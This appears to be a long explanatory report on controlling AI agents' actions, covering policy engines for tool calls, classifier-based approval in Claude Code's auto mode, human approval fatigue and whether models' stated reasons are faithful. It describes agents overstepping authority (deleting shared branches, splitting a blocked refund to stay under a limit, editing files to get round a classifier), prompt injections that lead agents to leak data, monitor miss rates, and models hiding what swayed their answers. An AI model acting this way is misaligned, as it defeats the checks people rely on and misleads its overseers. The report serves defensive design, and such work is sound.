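AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents, and its Policy component checks tool calls. The agent calls the company's functions as tools through AgentCore Gateway, and a policy engine attached to the gateway evaluates each call before the gateway passes it on. The check therefore runs outside the agent's code, whereas Uchibeke's hook runs inside the framework.

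Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed. The shop's rule would look roughly like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 200 };
```

The rule lets any logged-in caller issue a refund through the shop's gateway if the amount is under $200. The principal is whoever makes the request, and the rule does not restrict it to particular callers. The action is the function being called, the resource is the gateway, and `context.input` holds the call's arguments.

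Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids calls. The engine denies a call if any forbid rule matches it, and denies by default if no permit rule matches. No permit rule matches the $450 refund, so the engine denies it. Each of the three $150 refunds matches the permit rule above, and the engine allows them all.

The only possible decisions are allow and deny, so the shop has to build the manager's approval separately. It could add a second rule that permits larger amounts when the caller's login identifies them as a manager.

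If Cedar's engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, it ignores that rule, which can stop the check from failing closed. Ignoring a permit does no harm, because it can't let through a call that would otherwise be blocked. But suppose the shop had permitted all refunds and added a rule to forbid those of $200 or more. A call with no amount would cause an error in the forbidding rule, the engine would skip it, and the broad permit would let the call through. Cedar's validator, which compares rules with the declared inputs of each function, catches most such mistakes in advance. Narrow permits are still safer than broad ones with exceptions.

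Open Policy Agent is an older open-source engine that many companies already use to control access to servers and cloud services. Its language, Rego, is more flexible than Cedar and can return any structured answer, including "escalate" with the name of the manager to ask. The policy's author also has more to get right, since Rego denies by default only if the policy says so. A company that already runs Open Policy Agent and has people who know Rego could put the engine behind its own gateway. For the refund, the choice of engine makes little difference, because both evaluate the call using the facts that come with it, and neither has a record of the previous call unless another program supplies it.

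### Translating plain language into rules

AgentCore also lets an administrator describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Aegis similarly uses a model to turn descriptions into its own rule format. The model runs once, when someone writes the rule, so the check itself still gives the same answer every time. But a mistake in the translation affects every later call.

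*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a translation can fail: the model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the original text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. Suppose the shop's manager types "Agents may refund up to $200 per order without asking me." The refund function takes an order number and an amount, but not the total already refunded. A model could easily produce the rule above, which is valid Cedar and mentions refunds and $200, but limits each call instead of the total per order. It also blocks a refund of exactly $200, which the manager's sentence allows.

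Software can catch some errors in the rules. Amazon's tool compares the new rule with the functions' declared inputs and flags rules that would always or never apply. Palumbo and colleagues describe similar analyses that find contradictory or redundant rules. They also check meaning by confirming that each requirement in the text has at least one rule and that each rule has a requirement behind it. Neither of these checks would settle a case where the text is vague. The most useful test for the shop is probably a short list of cases with known answers, including sequences of actions. A manager who tested only single refunds of $150 and $450 would get the right result for both, but could miss an error that appears only across several refunds.

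### Rules that need a memory

The simplest fix for the split refund is to have the gateway keep a running total of refunds for each order and pass it to the engine with each call. Cedar can add the new amount to that total, so the engine can apply the rule on totals. Someone has to build this tracking into the gateway.

The check also has to work when calls arrive together. If the agent sends all three $150 refunds at once, each check may read a total of zero and all three may pass. Sigdel and Baral's algorithm would have this problem with parallel calls because it updates its counts only after a call has run. The gateway needs to reserve the amount when it allows a call and release it if the payment fails.

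Uchibeke calls such splitting "structuring", a banking term for breaking up transactions to stay under a limit, and acknowledges that the published version doesn't detect it. A draft of the next version adds running totals for each agent over a period of time. *Sapien: A Stateful Policy Engine for Autonomous AI Agents* is a related paper from October 2026.

Some rules need more than a total because they depend on where information came from and what happened before. Palumbo and colleagues built the Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems (PCAS) for such rules. A later version of their paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, renames the system FORGE. PCAS keeps a graph in which each message, tool call and result is a point, and an arrow runs from each of these events to any later event that may depend on it.

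In the paper's main example, an attacker has hidden instructions in a document from a vendor:

1. The agent reads the vendor's document. PCAS labels the result as untrusted.
2. The agent, following the hidden instructions, reads a confidential file. PCAS labels that result as sensitive.
3. The agent proposes an email to an outside address. PCAS traces the arrows back from the email and finds that it depends on both earlier results.
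4. The policy engine denies the email.

Each of the three calls might be acceptable by itself. Agents have good reasons to read vendors' documents, open confidential files and write to outsiders, and the danger comes from the combination. Palumbo and colleagues express the rule in a language based on Datalog, which derives new facts from known ones:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

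The engine denies action a if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Further rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the arrows, over any number of steps. This recursion is the main feature that PCAS has and the other engines mostly lack. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Cedar can't follow such a graph, and Open Policy Agent offers only a few fixed graph functions. They also contrast PCAS with Progent, whose rules restrict which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Progent could enforce the shop's limit on a single refund, but not a rule that relates one call to another.

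The shop could use the same language to write a different rule, one that denies a refund if the engine has already denied one on the same order and no manager has approved it since. That would stop the first $150 retry, which a rule on totals lets through. It would also block a fair claim for one $50 item if the customer had earlier asked for too much and been refused. It would miss an agent that split the refund from the start, so the shop would also need the rule on totals.

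PCAS's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and its graph is accurate. The engine can't detect a dependency if its arrow is missing from the graph, and extra arrows make it block actions unnecessarily. In a study of agents' shared memory that Shah and Kathrotia cite, engineers had to record between 75% and 90% of the links between pieces of data to stop the leaks they had measured.

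Unnecessary arrows are hard to avoid because nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model used. PCAS therefore treats each new message as depending on everything the model had read. Once an agent opens an untrusted document, everything it does later in that conversation counts as tainted. Shah and Kathrotia describe the same problem with summaries, where one untrusted line can cause the whole summary to be marked as untrusted. A strict rule about tainted actions can then block most of the agent's remaining work.

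### How well the checks did in tests

APort, Uchibeke's company, ran the contest mentioned above. Participants tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, and the top level carried a $5,000 prize. At the easiest level, the policy accepted any recipient and high amounts, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, the same model worked under a restrictive policy, and none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

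The result for the easiest level is good evidence that a language model alone is a poor barrier to fraud, since only 202 of the 788 attempts ended without the agent proposing a transfer. The result for the hardest level is less informative, because the policy may have ruled out every transfer. Uchibeke describes it as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", although another passage says that it allowed transfers to approved recipients. The engine denied all 1,911 calls that reached it. A bank whose agent can't move money is safe from this kind of fraud, but it has little use for the agent. The contest also had no honest customers, so the results don't measure how many legitimate transfers a workable policy would have blocked.

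All 879 attempts failed, but this could still have happened if attackers succeed about once in 300 attempts. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^879, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although some people probably tried the same idea many times. It also doesn't account for the fact that a rule that permits nothing doesn't fail at random. The remaining risk comes from things like a bug in the engine or a route around it, which participants were unlikely to find in a contest about persuasion. Uchibeke notes that they chose their own levels and leaned towards social engineering rather than technical attacks.

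Aegis searches the text of each call for signs of an attack, such as commands hidden in a database query. Yuan and colleagues put together 48 attacks in seven categories, based on published lists and earlier benchmarks, and Aegis blocked all of them. They also wrote the 22 patterns that Aegis looks for, so the test mostly confirms that the patterns match known techniques. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. It would also miss the $450 refund, which contains nothing suspicious, unless the shop added a rule about amounts.

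Yuan and colleagues then ran 500 harmless calls, and Aegis wrongly blocked six, or 1.2%. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would see 120 wrong blocks a day. Because the estimate rests on only six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The mix of calls matters even more, because all six were ordinary database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. An agent that analyses sales data might trigger that pattern constantly, while one that only issues refunds might never trigger it. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, but each exception is another rule that has to be written correctly.

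These checks add little delay compared with the second or more that a language model usually needs to produce its next step. On a local installation, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Uchibeke's cloud service took 53 milliseconds, excluding network travel time. Nian and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the Aegis paper, reasonably cite the 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that such checks are feasible.

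Other tests show how easily developers can fit rules to a benchmark. *Parallax* (2026) reports on a checker that blocked 277 of 280 attacks in its default setting and none of 50 harmless calls. The developers got these results after adding rules and 17 new patterns to close gaps they had found, so the checker may do less well on attacks they haven't seen. A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 harmless calls (36%). *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a checker with 170 rules that reached the right verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios on its developers' own benchmark. Four optional rules, written for compatibility with that benchmark, raised this to 97%.

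Another weakness of fixed lists of attacks is that real attackers change their approach when one fails. Palumbo and colleagues cite an evaluation of 12 published defences in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past all of them, with success rates above 90%. Those defences tried to detect or resist malicious text. A limit on refund amounts doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the request, so it should be harder to get past than a list of suspicious phrases.

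In their original abstract, Palumbo and colleagues report that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93% with PCAS, and that the runs with PCAS contained no policy violations. Both results can be true only if the remaining 7% were not violations. The agent probably failed to complete those tasks correctly, in which case "compliance" includes getting the task right.

The later version of the paper has fuller results for the same benchmark, τ²-bench, in which a model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a company's written rules. Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without enforcement, and all of them had the rules in their instructions. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63% to 77.5%, but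 Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81%. The later results are a better guide to what a company might gain, though the improvements are much smaller than the earlier jump from 48% to 93%, perhaps because that figure came from a narrower set of tasks or a stricter measure.

Two smaller experiments in the later version test blocking more directly. In the first, a document contained hidden instructions for a GPT-4.1-mini agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent them in all five trials. With PCAS, it sent them in none and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. In the second, several agents researched the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before using a government database. They made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it. The answers were correct in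 all 15 trials either way, but enforcement increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

Palumbo and colleagues report that Progent cut successful attacks from 41% to 2% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents encounter hidden instructions while doing office, banking and travel tasks. So rules about single calls can stop many attacks, at least when the attacker wants the agent to do something the original task didn't require.

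The people who built each system also tested it, and some of them sell it. The results can't be ranked against each other because each team chose its own attacks and policy.

### The cost in completed tasks

A test of a check needs to measure how much useful work gets through as well as how many attacks are stopped, because a check that blocked everything would stop every attack. Palumbo and colleagues measured both on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent, 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks, and repeated the whole set five times. For every result in the table, the agent's framework also repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

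| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Filter on tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| PCAS, checking where each argument came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| PCAS, blocking most actions after untrusted input | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The tool filter uses a language model to pick the tools that the user's request seems to need, and it blocks the rest. It stopped most of the attacks at about half the cost of the first PCAS policy. When taint spread through a whole conversation, as it did under the policy in the last row, the agent finished only a third of its harmless tasks.

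Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an agent handles 1,000 tasks and ten of them contain an attack, the first PCAS policy would prevent between one and two successful attacks and leave about 210 more tasks unfinished. That may be worthwhile if an attack could empty a bank account and a person can finish the blocked tasks, but it would not be worthwhile for an agent that books meeting rooms.

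Sigdel and Baral found an even steeper trade-off in 225 simulated runs. They replayed scripted sequences of tool calls, inserted unsafe actions and technical faults, and compared five sets of rules. With no rules, about 36% of tasks succeeded (16 of 45 runs). The strictest set blocked 68% of the unsafe actions, but under 7% of tasks succeeded (3 of 45). Lists of permitted tools blocked none of the unsafe actions, presumably because these actions misused permitted tools. The first set to block any added both rules about arguments and limits on the number and cost of calls, and it blocked about 60%. The drop in completed tasks is probably larger than a company would see with a real agent, since a script can't read the reason for a denial and try something else.

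A real agent can try again after a block, which helps to explain why success rose on the customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues found that, across the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which PCAS blocked at least one action, average success was 31 percentage points higher with enforcement than without it. In customer service, an agent that breaks the company's rules has usually already failed the task, so a block with an explanation gives it a chance to correct its mistake. Many AgentDojo tasks have no such rules, so a block only hinders the agent.

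*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for a policy system built at IBM. With GPT-4.1, success rose from 70% to 96% on 27 health-insurance tasks and from 28.5% to 66.2% on 26 office tasks. When the team added policies in stages, the improvements came from step-by-step instructions, warnings about unreliable functions and a rule that made the agent decline questions outside its remit, rather than from blocked tool calls. A company may well want these policies for their own sake, but most of what they provide is better guidance for the model.

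### What rule-based checks miss

An agent can do harm through actions that the rules allow. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a $150 pair of headphones arrived broken, and the agent accepts the claim. The amount is under the limit and "faulty item" is on the list of accepted reasons, so the engine allows the refund. The rule about reasons adds little protection, because the agent fills in the reason from what the customer said. Some of the airline rules in PCAS have the same weakness, because they rely on the passenger's stated reason for cancelling. Rules are stronger when they use facts that neither the agent nor the customer controls, such as the original price or a warehouse scan showing that the item came back.

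A check also can't stop calls that never reach it. Yuan and colleagues say Aegis doesn't protect against direct calls made outside their software. PCAS doesn't cover programs that open their own network connections, and in the AgentDojo tests it didn't check the agent's final written reply. The attacks that still succeeded after the engine blocked the attacker's tool calls did so through that reply. The shop can close the most obvious gap by giving only the gateway the key to the payment system, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway can't pay.

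Finally, the engine enforces its rules even when they are badly written. A rule that searches database commands for "DROP" in capitals will miss "drop", which most databases treat as the same instruction. Often the engine has no rule at all. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the instruction files that companies and developers write for their agents, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software to enforce them.

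A company can find some of these faults before they cost money. AgentCore has a mode that records the engine's decisions without blocking anything, so the shop could run a new rule in that mode for a few weeks and see which genuine refunds it would have stopped.

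## When should a person or a second AI model approve the action?

A rule can check whether a refund exceeds a limit, but not whether a customer's headphones really arrived broken. Many actions are harmless or harmful depending on what someone meant. Anthropic's article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Anthropic's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also stop the agent when a user did want them deleted.

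A company can handle such an action in three ways. It can show a person an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until they accept or reject the action. It can use a model-based check, in which a second AI model judges whether the action is acceptable. Or it can refuse the action and leave the agent to find another way. People tire of prompts, models misjudge, and refusals block legitimate work, so the choice depends on how often each of these happens. Most measurements of these problems come from coding agents, especially Claude Code.

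### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command, unless the user had turned the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a model approves actions on the user's behalf. At first only Team plan customers could use it, and only with an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

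Fixed rules decide most actions before they reach the second model. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode. Auto mode allows anything that only reads or searches. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

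The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a list of rules about what to block. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to allow a dangerous action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because they can contain text from outsiders. As a result, the classifier often lacks context. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier became less accurate on dangerous actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

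The classifier works in two stages:

1. The model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
2. If it does object, the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides.

When an action is blocked in Claude Code, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running unattended, the process ends instead.

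### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that a check blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful one that it lets through.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
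| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's employees. The company uses "overeager" to describe an agent that tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure, but it has the weakest support. It represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Its engineers also used the same set to tune the classifier's first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

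In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, somebody who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. So the model has trouble determining whether the user has agreed, which the rules couldn't settle either.

Most blocks can be false alarms even when the false positive rate is very low. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 calls are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. If every block went to a person, five out of six reviews would waste that person's time, which is a good reason to let the agent try again first.

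Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads each prompt carefully. The company advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### How well people do

Few people seem to read every approval prompt carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

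The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and a distracted reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

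The testers' detection rate also fell over a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This pattern is typical of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they see more prompts. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, which might explain some of the fall.

The study has other limits. The testers had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% doesn't apply to ambiguous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. It was also using the study to justify a change to its own product. Still, a split of 800 to 6 is large enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result for similar reviewers.

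The same article reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The comparison is weak, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach. Users' choices about settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

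Careful readers can also miss problems if the approval prompt contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

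Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an independent study in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model passed on to them, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules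 in advance (allow, ask or never) for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

In the second group, the model referred all seven out-of-scope actions to a person, so a person had approved every one that went ahead. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. The study measures whether people kept the assistant to its task, but a person may reasonably want something outside that task, such as the lounge pass.

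Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, saw at most 18 prompts, and had seven problems to find instead of one. A company can also use plain descriptions and limit the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that sending more actions to a person can make a policy less safe.

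### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests for computer operations, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could cover and how much was at stake. Each had a fixed list of targets that the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (about 20%).

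Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. The test environments kept operational records, such as the list of running jobs, in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the file instead, and auto mode allows such edits without running the classifier. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

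The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of cases. Of the 91 actions the classifier checked, it missed 64 (70%). Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side under similar names, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that might show who owns which job. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and somebody had noticed each of them, so they were probably easier to recognise as dangerous. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs doesn't reveal a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

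Tasks that involved deleting old files from storage produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without them, the miss rate would still be 64% (37 of 58). The test used one agent model, simulated systems and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. Another model judged whether each action was safe and agreed with a human reviewer on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

Anthropic's August article doesn't discuss this test, but it describes changes that give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. None of the changes it lists would make the classifier check edits inside the project folder.

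The miss rate depends heavily on the cases, so a shop that wants to know how well a model would judge refunds has to test it on its own refund cases, including some difficult ones.

### Showing the approver what an action does

An approver who sees only a command has to guess what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, which normally removes temporary files. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a second model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and undoes them otherwise.

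The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, and 102 safe versions with the same request and command.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the safe tasks. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results don't measure the product Anthropic sells. They also built this set of tasks themselves, and it includes no attacker who adapts to Caper.

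The shop's gateway can calculate the effect of a refund in advance, even though the shop can't try the refund and then undo it. A manager who sees only "Refund $150 on order 7731?" has very little information to judge the request. Adding "Total refunded would be $300. A request for $450 was denied earlier in this conversation" gives the manager a reason to check before approving.

### Auto mode becomes the default

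Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Besides the study of testers, Anthropic cites three other pieces of evidence:

- Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so they may also have been doing different work.
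- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.
- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 prompt injection attacks, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

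Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise plans and for customers who use Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within about a month. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page shows that from version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode, without the earlier restriction to certain plans. Administrators can still choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

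### Who should decide about a refund?

An approval prompt is worth its cost if

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, H is the loss if nobody does, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose that 2% of refund requests are improper and that a manager's time costs $1 per prompt. If the manager catches 17% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, checking a $450 refund saves $1.53 on average and checking a $150 refund saves $0.51. Only the larger refund is worth checking. If the manager has already clicked through 50 prompts and catches 5%, the saving on the $450 refund falls to $0.45, and neither is. A shop that sends every refund to a manager could therefore make the important checks worthless.

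H is lower when a mistake can be reversed. If the shop can recover a mistaken refund, the loss is smaller than the amount paid. H may be high for an email that discloses a customer's address, even though no money has moved.

For the shop, this suggests roughly the following division:

| Proposed action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refund with the order's total under $200 and a warehouse scan of the returned item | A rule allows it |
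| Refund with the order's total under $200, based only on the customer's word | A second model, which sends doubtful cases to a manager |
| Refund that brings the order's total to $200 or more | A manager |
| Refund to an account that didn't pay for the order | A rule refuses it |
| Message containing another customer's details | A rule refuses it where software can detect the details |

If 30 of the shop's 1,000 daily refunds reach the limit and the model flags another ten as doubtful, the manager reads 40 prompts a day instead of 1,000. The rule on totals wouldn't stop the first $150 payment of the split refund, but a model that can read the earlier tool calls might flag it as a second attempt at the $450 refund.

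However, the shop can't copy auto mode exactly, because in Claude Code the user's messages show what the user has authorised, while in the shop they come from a customer, who has no authority to approve a refund. The model has to treat the customer's messages as claims and compare them with the shop's policy, using facts that the gateway supplies directly, such as the order history.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who already divide the work in a similar way. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples show that the arrangement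 is practical, but not how many incidents it prevents.

The shop also needs to decide what happens when no manager is available. A large refund can usually wait until morning. An agent that has to act within minutes needs somebody on call, or a safe action to take if nobody answers.

Finally, the shop can measure d. It can plant occasional false requests among the real ones, make sure that approving them pays nobody, and record the share that the managers reject. If that share starts to fall, the shop should send the managers fewer prompts.

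## How can an organisation explain an agent's decision to the people concerned?

When an agent refuses a refund, the customer will want to know why. Other people may ask about the same decision for different reasons, and an answer that helps one person can be useless to another.

| Who asks | What they want to do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Contest the refusal | The rule, the facts the shop relied on, and how to reach a person |
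| Manager | Correct the mistake | What the agent tried, what went through and which setting allowed it |
| Security investigator | Contain an attack | Which credentials and outside text played a part, and which other sessions look similar |
| Auditor or regulator | Verify compliance | The recorded fields, the policy version and grounds to trust the log |
| Board | Decide how much risk to accept | How often this happens, what it costs and what a fix would cost |

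The company has to keep some of this information internal. An investigator needs to know how the shop spotted a suspicious pattern, but a customer who was trying to cheat could use the same information to avoid detection next time.

### Rules, records and the model's own account

An explanation of what the refund agent did could be the rule that applied, the record of events, or the model's own account of its reasons, and these are based on very different evidence.

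The rule is the most reliable explanation of the decision. The policy engine blocked the $450 refund because the rule only allows refunds under $200, and the engine checked nothing else. Anyone who has the rule and the amount can confirm this.

The record covers what the agent did and in what order. This matters because, as *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out, an agent's decision is usually a series of tool calls, not a single answer. In the shop, the first $150 refund came eight seconds after the block. The timing suggests that the block led to the split, but doesn't prove it. Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did, but not what it relied on.

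The manager can get the model's own account by asking the agent why it split the refund. The agent might answer that smaller refunds reach customers faster. This is plausible and could be true, but according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other output, with no special access to how it reached its decision. The model may also tell users what they want to hear. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes the same problem in agents, whose stated reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact.

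Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is better evidence than an answer given afterwards, because the text can influence what the model does next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning tended to be accurate when the model needed it to get the task right. But it also cites work showing that models can keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Dividing $450 by three takes little reasoning, so the refund agent's chain of thought might not contain the real reason for the split.

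### How often are the stated reasons the real ones?

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the hint appears in the model's reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as an answer that the user seems to favour. When a hint changed the answer, the model acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

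A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they recognise internally, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, the answer a customer sees is a worse guide to the decision than the reasoning, so a company should store both if the model's provider makes the reasoning available.

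Multiple-choice questions are some way from decisions about customers. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
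2. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that attribute.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Random variation should produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other, so a clear imbalance means that the attribute had an effect.
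5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a justification. If it did so in no more than 30% of the differing pairs, the researchers report an "unverbalized bias".

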